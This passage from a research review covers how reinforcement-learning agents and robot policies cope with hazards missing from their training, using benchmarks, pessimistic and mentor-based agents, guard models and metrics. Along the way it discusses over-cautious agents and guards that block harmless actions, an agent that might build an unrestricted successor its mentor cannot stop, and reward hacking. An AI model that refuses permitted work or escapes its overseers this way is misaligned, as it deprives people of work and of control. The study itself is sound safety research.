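from every action, so the actions differ only in how much is at stake. A guess of 0 wins 1 or loses about 0.22, while a guess of 9 wins 10 or loses about 1.22. On pictures of clothes, the cautious agents chose lower digits than the others did.

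Another version restores the help action but penalises its use when a signal in the input shows that no help is available. The cautious agents often asked for help with clothes when it was available, and never otherwise. But they were also cautious with familiar digits. When the algorithm optimised for one picture at a time and help was available, 1-of-20 named 84% of digits correctly and asked for help on 10%. An agent that averaged over its networks named 99% correctly.

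The method also works only if the agent has enough experience with the cautious action. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1% of the digits, preparing for the worst case no longer made the agent cautious. The networks had not learned that asking for help reliably earns a small reward, so the reward they predicted for it was as uncertain as for any other action.

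In the last task, a car drives along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. It earns 1 for each space it advances, loses 2 for each ditch space it crosses, and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appear only in the ditches in the familiar environment but can appear on the road in the new one. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds, while those that ignored the uncertainty almost always drove at full speed.

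Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that some of the networks generalized the penalty for hitting an obstacle in the ditch to obstacles on the road, and the cautious agents prepared in case those networks were right. In the driving task, then, only the hazard's location is new. The picture tasks contain new kinds of things, but the pictures are not dangerous in themselves. Unlike Lavaland, none of these tasks includes a new kind of thing that is itself dangerous.

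Like the Lavaland robot, these agents plan in the new environment with a known model of how it works, and only the reward is uncertain. This setup doesn't cover the researchers' opening example, a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time, because snow also changes how the car moves. Their algorithm keeps a separate entry for every state, which limits it to small environments.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the approach to environments where the agent cannot always observe its reward. An agent that always observes its reward could eventually learn a new state's value by trying it, but an agent in this setting might never learn that value, so it may have to stay cautious.

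### Is it fair to expect an agent to pass?

Someone could object that tests like Lavaland ask for the impossible:

1. Nothing in the agent's training marks the new thing as bad.
2. The agent has no other source of information about it.
3. Therefore, if the agent avoids it, this is either luck or a general fear of anything new.

The argument is valid. If both premises hold, the agent has the same information whether the new thing is lava or gold. If the agent enters with probability $p$, it passes a lava test with probability $1-p$ and a gold test with probability $p$. The two probabilities add up to 1, so even a more skilled agent can't improve one score without lowering the other.

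Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the general version the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Many theoretical results avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone periodically resets it. Neither assumption holds when a mistake does permanent damage, such as when a robot drives into lava.

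Premise 1 is often false, because a new hazard may share features with a familiar one. Cubes and sofas are both solid, and the driving agents could learn about obstacles from the ditch. But shared features can also mislead an agent. In Lavaland's reward-hacking condition, one of the sensors gives similar readings for lava and the target, so an agent that relied on that similarity would head for the lava.

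Uncertainty is a weaker answer to unfamiliar kinds of hazard. Disagreement among networks can show that something is new, which makes it a useful signal for calling a human. But it doesn't show whether the new thing is dangerous, since a pot of gold could cause as much disagreement as lava. The agent may also fail to notice that something is new, as when it mistakes a letter o for a zero.

Built-in pessimism makes an agent avoid whatever it is uncertain about, which is the general fear of novelty in the objection's conclusion. It can still be useful, because it lets the designer supply a judgement that no training level contained, that a bad surprise in this setting would do more harm than a good one would do good. That is reasonable for a surgical robot, especially if it can fall back on a familiar action that is safe. Pessimism is much less useful when every available action is unfamiliar,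 because the agent then has no such fallback.

Premise 2 depends on how the test is designed. It fails if the agent can ask someone who knows about lava, or if it learned about lava from text before training began. A test that withholds all such help is still informative, but it measures how strongly the agent avoids novelty. If every new object in the test is harmful, an agent that avoids everything new gets a perfect score, so the test should include some harmless new objects.

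### Pessimism and a mentor

Two theoretical proposals combine pessimism with a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can act in the agent's place. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers a countable set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions. It updates the probability of each one as it gains experience. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. Calling this set $\mathcal M_t^\beta$, it follows

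$$\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect if model $\nu$ is true. The agent hands control to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor could do sufficiently better, with a random margin, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety result concerns an event $E$, such as driving into lava, that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except when the mentor is choosing the action, is at least

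$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses an alternative model that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the agent's initial belief in this alternative divided by $w(\mu)$. Because the two models make identical predictions until $E$ happens, no experience before then can make the alternative less probable relative to $\mu$. The lava weight stayed undetermined in Lavaland for the same reason. If $\beta$ is high enough, the alternative stays among the models the agent considers, so causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero.

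The designers don't need to describe $E$ or even think of it. But the bound can require extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.001 and $c_E$ is 0.01, a 99% guarantee needs $\beta=0.9999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which could greatly increase the agent's belief in the true model.

The result assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true one, that its set of possible mentor policies includes the mentor's, and that a program could recognise $E$ within certain limits on time and memory. It protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor never causes that catastrophe. The main drawback is that the agent is computationally tractable only with a very simple set of models. The results also do not establish how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

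*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves a similar effect more simply. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

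Suppose that $L$ is 999 and that the agent assigns probability $p$ to receiving −999 forever from now on. Even if everything goes perfectly otherwise, its expected value is at most

$$(1-p)\cdot1-999p=1-1000p,$$

so a probability of 0.2% is enough to bring in the mentor. A larger $L$ makes the agent react to smaller probabilities.

The agent's fear of novelty comes from a prior that favours short programs. A program that says "the first time the robot touches lava, all rewards become −L" is short, so it starts with a fair amount of weight, and the agent's experience cannot rule it out before the robot touches lava. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

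$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does. $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant. Each extra bit needed to describe a catastrophe therefore doubles the $L$ that guarantees protection.

The agent becomes less cautious about $E$ as mentors set precedents by causing it. If $L$ is 1,000 times the threshold, the theorem rules out the agent's own policy causing any of the first 36 occurrences of $E$, but not the 37th. This suits harmless events that mentors cause routinely, but a mentor who makes the same mistake often enough can also remove the protection against it.

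To learn useful new behaviour, the agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor, and does so less often over time. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the share of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor shrinks, and they give a rate of convergence, which the 2020 result lacked. Their safety bound also does not weaken as the environment becomes more complex. They assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that real rewards are never negative.

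No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. They acknowledge that it would refuse beneficial new actions as well as harmful ones, including actions that would achieve results no mentor could. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

Both proposals make the agent avoid causing anything unprecedented, without teaching it that lava is bad, and leave the mentor to decide which new things are worth trying. They take the objection's conclusion about general fear as given and use the mentor to reduce the drawbacks of that fear.

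### When to ask for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help an agent needs. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. The researchers want both the agent's added risk, compared with the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help to approach zero as the run gets longer.

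They first prove that this is impossible in general, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. The mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others, so an agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most of them.

The small risks add up. With 10,000 sections, the construction can give a wrong guess an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, an agent that guesses wrong half the time has a survival probability of about $e^{-12.5}$, or 4 in a million.

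The goal becomes achievable under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and the mentor's advice must carry over to similar situations. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, this second assumption is

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le c\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

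for some constant $c$. The closer the situations $s$ and $s'$, the less the agent risks by using advice from one in the other.

The algorithm mostly follows its current prediction of what the mentor would do. Before acting, it looks for a similar enough situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and if it finds none, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. The predictions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps any single mistake from being very dangerous.

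In their 2025 work, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets them. Both the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow roughly in proportion to

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. This grows more slowly than $T$, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient, but in many dimensions the difference is slight. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, a million steps give about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 534,000 in ten. The researchers expect that a set of initial training data could reduce this considerably, since the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

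Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, and it needs to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The measure of similarity must also reflect danger. They give the example of a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps once it is wider than 3 millimetres, so that spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would have to count as very different. A live cable that looks like a piece of rope poses the same problem. If the agent judges similarity by appearance and the mentor has already told it to pick up a rope, it will pick up the cable without asking.

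## Hazards described in words or known from pretraining

An agent that hasn't learned to tell a live cable from a rope might still avoid the cable if someone has warned it about cables. It might also know about cables from pretraining on text and images. Either source weakens the objection that no agent could know an unfamiliar thing is dangerous. But the agent still has to connect this information to what it sees and does.

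### Constraints written as sentences

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced HazardWorld, a benchmark that gives agents written warnings. In the grid version, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a map scattered with lava, water and grass. Each episode comes with one sentence that determines which terrain is dangerous, so water may be harmless in one episode and forbidden in the next. The cost function $c(s,a,x)$ therefore depends on the sentence $x$ as well as the state $s$ and action $a$.

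The sentences express three types of constraint. A budgetary constraint limits how many times the agent may enter a terrain, and a relational constraint sets a minimum distance the agent must keep from a terrain. A sequential constraint makes a terrain dangerous only after a certain event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

The researchers collected the sentences by showing online workers a rule and asking them to explain it to another person. They got 984 usable sentences for the grid and 2,381 for a robot version built on Safety Gym, where the warnings are about objects such as vases, pillars and gremlins. They trained the agent with 80% of the sentences and kept the other 20% for the test.

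The test holds out the wording of the warnings but not the hazards. Yang and colleagues state that the set of possible constraints is the same in training and in the test, and that set is small. With three terrains and budgets from 0 to 5, the grid allows only 18 budgetary rules, and its sequential rules can pair the terrains in only nine ways.

Their agent has two parts. An interpreter reads the sentence, marks the forbidden cells in the agent's seven-by-seven view and estimates how many violations the sentence allows. A policy network then chooses a move using the view, the marks and the number of violations still allowed. If the sentence forbids water after grass, the interpreter should start marking water only after the agent has stepped on grass.

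In the main test, the researchers changed the key's value from 3 to −3. They let the policy keep learning from the new reward, without any true cost signal, but kept the interpreter fixed, so only the reading of new sentences was zero-shot.

The main baseline was a single network that processed the sentence and the view together. In the grid, the two-part agent earned more reward and violated fewer constraints. Across both versions of HazardWorld, it earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison agents and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. Yang and colleagues still consider the benchmark far from solved.

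A second test came closer to giving agents a new rule. Agents trained under one constraint at a time had to obey several at once, with the original reward and no further training. The two-part agent added together the marks for each constraint and again did better than the single network.

A warning about acid would be much harder for the interpreter to process. Its vocabulary comes from the training sentences, which don't include the word, and it was never trained to mark acid cells. The weights for both the word and the cell would therefore be untrained.

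### Reading warnings with a pretrained model

A pretrained language model has probably learned the word "acid". *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used two such models to detect when an agent had broken a written rule. The agents never received the true cost signal.

First, GPT-3.5 rewrites the warning in a short, clear form. A smaller model, the encoder, then turns the rewritten warning into a list of numbers $h_c$ that represents its meaning. At each step, a program describes the agent's situation in words using fixed templates, and the encoder turns this description into a second list, $h_o$. The predicted cost is

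$$\hat c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c,h_o)>T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the cosine measures how similar the two lists are and $T$ is a threshold. If the warning is about lava and the description mentions stepping on lava, the similarity should be high and the agent pays a cost.

On randomly arranged grid maps, the encoder detected 86.6% of violations without adaptation to the task. After the researchers trained it further on pairs of warnings, labelled by whether they forbade the same thing, it detected 98.0%. The lower figure is more relevant to unfamiliar hazards because it depends on what the encoder learned from general text. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a network that had not learned from general text, the cost predictions were very poor and the agent's training collapsed.

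The rewriting also helped. On a map filled with lava except for one winding path, agents averaged 3.2 violations per episode with it and 6.8 without it.

About 10% of the steps that the fine-tuned system flagged were not violations. Lou and colleagues suggest that these false alarms taught their agents to also avoid moves that were merely risky, which would explain why those agents were sometimes safer than agents trained on the true cost.

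Each task had only 20 constraints, and Lou and colleagues report no results for constraints held out of training. To extend the method to acid, someone would also have to make sure the program could recognise and mention it. With the language model, nobody has to write a cost function for each warning, but a person still has to decide what the descriptions cover.

### What "held out" means after pretraining

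A written warning covers only the dangers its writer thought to mention. Pretraining, the initial training on large collections of text and images, can cover many more. Few people would think to tell a household robot not to put a fork into a power socket, but the web text used to train a model probably includes warnings against it.

Pretraining limits what a test can hold out. Researchers can guarantee that an agent in a gridworld has never encountered lava, but with a pretrained model they can usually guarantee only that a hazard was absent from fine-tuning. The model may then pass because of something in its pretraining data, or fail because it did not use what it had learned from that data.

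*HAZARD Challenge* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model using such knowledge. In its simulation, an agent rescues objects from a fire, a flood or a strong wind. The test uses one room and one outdoor area held out of training, but all three disasters also occur in training.

GPT-4 had no training on the task. It received a written description of the disaster and of each object's value, distance and condition, then chose where to go, and a path-finding program moved the agent there. GPT-4 saved 77.8% of the objects' value in fires, compared with 46.1% for an agent trained with PPO. In wind, the figures were 31.1% and 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because the PPO agent was rewarded for picking up and dropping objects correctly, regardless of their value or any damage. In the default setting, the fire and flood could not harm the agent.

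GPT-4 made its decisions in words. A vision-language-action model has to turn its knowledge into movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual design: one network processes camera images, a language model combines them with a written instruction, and a third component produces commands for the robot. The first two parts start from pretrained models. Developers then fine-tune the whole system on demonstrations of robots performing tasks, usually by minimising

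$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t},\,l)\Big],$$

where $l$ is the instruction, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed so far and $a_t$ is the action in the demonstration. The policy learns to make the demonstrated actions more probable.

This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, and the formula has no term for reward or cost. If every demonstration shows a robot completing a harmless task, nothing in the fine-tuning favours stopping when the task is dangerous, so any caution has to come from pretraining and remain after fine-tuning.

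### Harmless skills in dangerous tasks

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such caution persists. They built pairs of simulated tasks that require nearly the same movements but differ in whether the result is harmful. For example, a robot must place a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the unsafe one. The full collection covers 51 dangerous tasks, and the main experiment used ten pairs.

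The researchers fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks. They kept all the unsafe instructions and episodes for the test.

A clumsy robot may fail to do harm because it drops the object, so Chen and colleagues also recorded when a robot "committed", meaning its hand or the object reached a position from which the outcome was imminent. The table gives averages over the ten pairs, calculated from their results for each task.

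| Model | Safe task completed | Unsafe task completed | Committed, safe task | Committed, unsafe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 14% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 53% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 68% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 66% | 61% |

The models completed the dangerous tasks almost as often as the harmless ones. They generally got better at both during fine-tuning, although they had trained only on the harmless ones. In one of the exceptions, NORA committed in 48% of the safe episodes of a microwave task but in only 8% of those with an egg. That could be caution, but the egg might also have been harder to recognise or handle.

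Chen and colleagues suggest that the models have relevant knowledge that fine-tuning suppresses or bypasses. As evidence, they report that Qwen3-VL-32B, a pretrained vision-language model, flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the set when asked whether the robot's next step could cause harm. But it did not flag the robot throwing away valuables, and it did flag a third of the safe fire-related scenes.

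This evidence is indirect because the judge is a separate model and was asked explicitly about safety, whereas the robots were only given an instruction to carry out. The judge also relied heavily on the words, catching 92% of the hazards from text alone but 24% from the image alone. Asking each robot's own language model the same question, before and after fine-tuning, would be a better test of whether the knowledge was lost or just unused.

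The researchers also added demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot starts a dangerous task and then returns to a safe position. With equal numbers of refusals and safe demonstrations, π0 completed 4% of unsafe tasks, down from 33%, and its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. In a similar comparison on a real robot arm, which used harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for a baby, π0 completed 39.6% of the unsafe tasks before refusal training and 0.4% after.

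Refusal training includes the unsafe instructions, so these hazards are no longer held out. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly on pairs whose safe and unsafe versions look and sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models partly learned to recognise surface patterns. Leaving every fire-related refusal out of training and then testing on fire would show whether the refusals carry over to a kind of danger that the training didn't cover.

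### When more skill means less harm

*HazardArena* might suggest that better robots are more dangerous, but Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, found the opposite. They made 66 simulated scenes by adding dangers and restrictions to ordinary tasks, such as hot cookware, fragile objects and limits on force. Each episode has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the robot completed the task and whether it violated a safety limit:

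| Policy | Success, no violation | Success with violation | Failure, no violation | Failure with violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed the most tasks and violated a limit in 21% of episodes, while ACT completed the fewest and violated a limit in 49%. OpenVLA-OFT also did the least harm of the models tested in *HazardArena*, but it was the least capable of them.

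The hazard's role probably explains the difference. In Lyu and colleagues' scenes, the robot has to avoid a hot pan while doing a harmless task, so precise movement helps it do both. In *HazardArena*, the instructed task is harmful, so a robot that follows instructions more skilfully does more harm.

Lyu and colleagues also varied the scenes in ten of these tasks. Layout changes, including extra hazards and less room to move, reduced safety the most. Poorer visibility also made the robots less safe, sometimes before it had much effect on their success rate. Ordinary rewording of the instructions had little effect, but ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions had a larger one. These results help identify what makes a policy unsafe, but they don't show how policies handle held-out hazards, because Lyu and colleagues do not specify which dangers were absent from the policies' training.

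### Familiar objects in a dangerous arrangement

Robots also fail when the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from how objects are arranged. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot clearing a desk. The robot can safely remove an object in one layout, but in another that object supports something heavy, which falls when its support is removed.

Each test case has three matched scenes. The safe scene has an ordinary layout, and the hazardous scene rearranges the same objects to create a danger. The control scene moves the objects by about the same amount without creating a danger, for example by putting a heavy object beside its support instead of on top. The benchmark has 143 test case templates, grouped into seven families that include collapsing supports, doors that swing into objects and plastic placed in a hot pan.

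On average, five robot policies succeeded in 87.1% of the safe scenes but caused harm in 83.4% of the hazardous ones. No policy caused harm in more than 1.4% of the control scenes, so the unusual appearance of the hazardous scenes does not explain the harm. In more than 90% of the matched pairs of safe and hazardous scenes, the policies' first eight actions were identical.

Two other models that predict how a scene will develop did no better, causing harm in 81.4% and 86.4% of hazardous scenes. In tests with real robots, three policies caused harm in 82.4% of hazardous trials, although they succeeded in only 59.0% of safe ones.

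People can see these dangers easily. Ten volunteers judged whether the proposed action would cause harm in 30 of the scenes, half of them hazardous. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hazardous and safe scenes, was 95.7%. This is not quite a fair comparison with the policies, because the volunteers were prompted to look for a hazard. But Liu and colleagues report that models performed close to chance when asked to predict consequences. The models were much better at questions about the layout, such as whether one object was supporting another, so their main difficulty was apparently in working out what would follow from it.

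The researchers used released versions of the policies and did not control what the policies were originally trained on. Some families also fit the idea of a changed layout less well than others. In one, the danger is a grip too shallow to hold a bottle, which seems to depend on the robot's technique as much as on where the bottle stands.

### A guard tested on new hazards

Liu and colleagues then added a guard, which earlier studies call a shield or blocker. The guard is a smaller pretrained vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, that they fine-tuned on examples from *EnvTrap* labelled as safe or hazardous. It receives the scene and the proposed action, and blocks the action if it predicts harm.

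The guard's training excluded some hazards in two ways. The first was to hold out 20% of the templates. With the guard, the five policies caused harm in 7.2% of hazardous scenes on the whole benchmark and 8.0% on the held-out templates. The gap is very small, but the held-out templates belong to the same seven families as the rest, so the result resembles a good score on new levels from a generator the agent has already trained on.

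For the second, they asked GPT-5 to invent hazards without showing it the *EnvTrap* categories or any of the guard's training data. They kept two of its proposals. In one, an object sits in the gap of a drawer and falls when the robot opens the drawer. In the other, the robot pushes a door into an object. The researchers trained three policies on safe versions of these tasks, then froze the policies and the guard before introducing the hazards.

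| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in hazardous scenes | 84.2% (101 of 120) | 24.2% (29 of 120) |
| Success in safe scenes | 63.3% (76 of 120) | 55.8% (67 of 120) |

The guard prevented most of the harm, but the remaining harm rate was three times that on the held-out templates. The loss of nine successes in safe scenes could be due to chance, although all three policies lost some.

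Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the door hazard reuses a mechanism from *EnvTrap*, since the guard had already trained on moving parts that hit nearby objects. The combined figures could therefore hide a weaker result for the drawer. If the guard did as well on the door as on the held-out templates, allowing harm in about 5 of 60 episodes, the drawer would account for the other 24 cases, a rate of 40%. The drawer hazard is also somewhat familiar, because *EnvTrap* contains many objects that fall when something moves beneath them.

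Some of the guard's ability came from pretraining. Without fine-tuning on *EnvTrap*, the same Qwen model reduced harm on the benchmark to 25.7%, but success in safe scenes was only 58.6%. With the fine-tuned guard, harm was 7.1% and success in safe scenes was 81.8%, averaged over two policies. Without a guard, those two policies caused harm in 86% of hazardous scenes and succeeded in 89% of safe ones.

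Assuming the untuned guard was tested on the same two policies, it prevented about 70% of the harm but also about a third of the successes. It could distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones to some extent, but it blocked far too many harmless ones. On GPT-5's hazards, the fine-tuned guard prevented 71% of the harm and 12% of the successes. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that fine-tuning helped on new hazards mainly by reducing false alarms.

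Liu and colleagues measured task success only in the safe scenes, so in hazardous scenes a guard that leaves the robot standing in front of the drawer gets the same score as one that prompts it to move the object and then open the drawer.

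## Telling apart the reasons an agent fails

The harm rate alone does not show why an agent caused or avoided harm. A robot that stands still in front of a dangerous drawer does no harm, whether it has recognised the danger or got stuck. A robot that opens the drawer may have missed an object in the gap, or detected it and carried on. These cases need different remedies. More varied training levels could help an agent that memorised a route, but not one whose sensors can't detect the hazard.

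### Six causes

Suppose an agent does badly on a new level with lava in it. The table lists six possible causes.

| Cause | What the agent does | Measurement that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised route | Repeats its training moves whatever has changed | Overlap between its path and its training path |
| Hazard not perceived | Finds its way well, but takes the same path with or without the lava | Hiding the lava makes no difference, and its internal activity carries no trace of lava |
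| Hazard perceived but not treated as dangerous | Enters the lava although it has registered it | Its internal activity or its own words identify the lava, but its path does not change |
| Danger recognised too late | Brakes or swerves, but still ends up in the lava | Catastrophe rate by the distance at which the lava comes into view |
| General loss of competence | Wanders or gets stuck, with or without lava | Completion rate on copies of the level without lava |
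| Over-caution | Stops or keeps away, even from harmless things | Timeout rate on levels with harmless objects |

An agent may ignore lava because it memorised a route or because it cannot perceive lava. Testers can tell these cases apart by removing the lava and moving the starting position. An agent that memorised a route will get lost, while one that cannot perceive lava will still find the goal.

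### Counting outcomes separately

If each of $N$ test episodes ends at the goal, in a catastrophe or in a timeout, the catastrophe rate and timeout rate are

$$C=\frac{n_{\text{catastrophe}}}{N},\qquad T=\frac{n_{\text{timeout}}}{N},$$

and the success rate is $1-C-T$. The safety generalisation gap is $C_{\text{test}}-C_{\text{train}}$.

Average return can hide all of these. In the five-by-five lava grid, the goal earns 1, lava −1 and a timeout 0. Suppose two agents each play 100 unseen levels:

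| | Goal | Lava | Timeout | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Agent B | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.4 |

The returns are equal, but A died in 30% of the levels and B in none. If neither agent entered lava in training, the safety generalisation gap is 30 percentage points for A and zero for B.

B's clean record could come from caution or incompetence. Testers can find out which by copying each level and replacing the lava with floor. If B finishes 95 of the copies, the lava must be stopping it, which points to over-caution. If it finishes only 42, it is bad at finding goals and may seldom have come near the lava.

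The copies also make it possible to calculate the catastrophe rate among episodes the agent could have completed. Let $k_i$ be 1 if the agent completes the safe copy of level $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c_i$ be 1 if it has a catastrophe on the original. Then

$$C_{\text{able}}=\frac{\sum_i k_i c_i}{\sum_i k_i}.$$

Suppose an agent enters lava in 10 of 100 levels. It can finish the safe copies of only 20 of the 100 levels, and 9 of its 10 deaths occur in the original versions of those 20. Its catastrophe rate is 10% overall but 45% on the levels it has the skill to finish. The overall rate would probably rise if the agent became more skilled without becoming more careful.

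Chen and colleagues deal with incompetence differently, by recording how far a robot gets towards causing harm. Besides completion and commitment, they count an "attempt" when the robot's hand comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. When told to push an object into a power socket, NORA completed the task in 34% of episodes and VLA-Adapter in 36%. NORA would look slightly safer if judged only by completed harm, but it reached the point where harm was imminent in 62% of episodes, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter.

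### Matched controls

A matched control is a copy of a test level with the hazard removed and everything else kept as similar as possible. If an agent completes the control but not the original, neither the length of the route nor a general loss of competence can explain the failure.

One way to remove a danger is to delete the obstacle that poses it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated driving scenes with the same site, camera views and vehicle speed, and deleted the obstacle from one scene in each pair. Any difference in the planned path must then come from the obstacle, but this control doesn't show whether the model is reacting to danger or to the presence of any object.

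Swapping the hazard for something harmless tests whether an agent is responding to the hazard itself. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave language models control of a simulated robot arm and replaced, for example, a bacterial culture with sterile medium or a knife with a wooden spoon. A model that refuses to move the spoon is not responding to the blade. *EnvTrap*'s control scenes likewise replace the dangerous layout with a harmless one.

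Controls matter just as much when researchers look inside a network. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) measured how three robot models' internal activity changed during videos in which a danger developed. The vision and language layers reacted more strongly as the harm approached, while the layers that generate actions reacted less. Controlling for motion and changes in appearance cut the effect in the vision and language layers to about a third, so most of their apparent sensitivity to danger was probably sensitivity to those two factors.

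### No catastrophes in 100 levels

An agent with no catastrophes in a test may still have a substantial catastrophe rate. If the true rate is $p$ and the levels are independent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in $n$ levels is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For 100 levels,

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03.$$

An agent that causes no catastrophes on 100 levels could still have a true catastrophe rate of about 3%. The upper limit on the rate after $n$ levels without a catastrophe is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such levels.

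Some studies report a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly higher upper limit. For example, in one experiment in *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct 79 of a language model's errors and corrected none. They reported an upper limit of 4.6% on the method's success rate, whereas the one-sided calculation gives 3.7%.

Repeated runs on the same level provide less evidence than runs on different levels. Alt ran each model ten times per task and condition with the objects in fixed positions. The benchmark has 11,480 episodes but only eleven tasks, so Alt calculated the uncertainty in the main comparisons from differences between tasks.

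### What a CoinRun agent perceives

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues traced an agent's failures to what its network had perceived. They trained a PPO agent until it failed only about 1 in 200 levels of CoinRun, where it had to dodge buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava. They then used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network's activity raises or lowers its prediction of success. In one layer, they found features that responded to particular kinds of object.

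In one failure, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The network has no memory and receives only the current image, so the agent drifted towards the hidden buzzsaw, which came back into view too late to avoid. In another case, the network misidentified the agent's own figure as a buzzsaw, and its predicted chance of success fell from 94% to 85% for one step. The error was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, but a lasting error could make an agent over-cautious.

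To check that the features mattered, the researchers edited the network to ignore chosen hazards. If $v$ is the direction in the layer's activity that corresponds to buzzsaws, the edit multiplies the activity by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

which removes the part that points along $v$ before it reaches the next layer. They made a separate edit for enemies moving left and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard.

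| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Editing the network sharply raised deaths from the hazard it could no longer detect properly, while the agent's other abilities stayed intact. An agent that fails to perceive a hazard should show this pattern. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also raised deaths from right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

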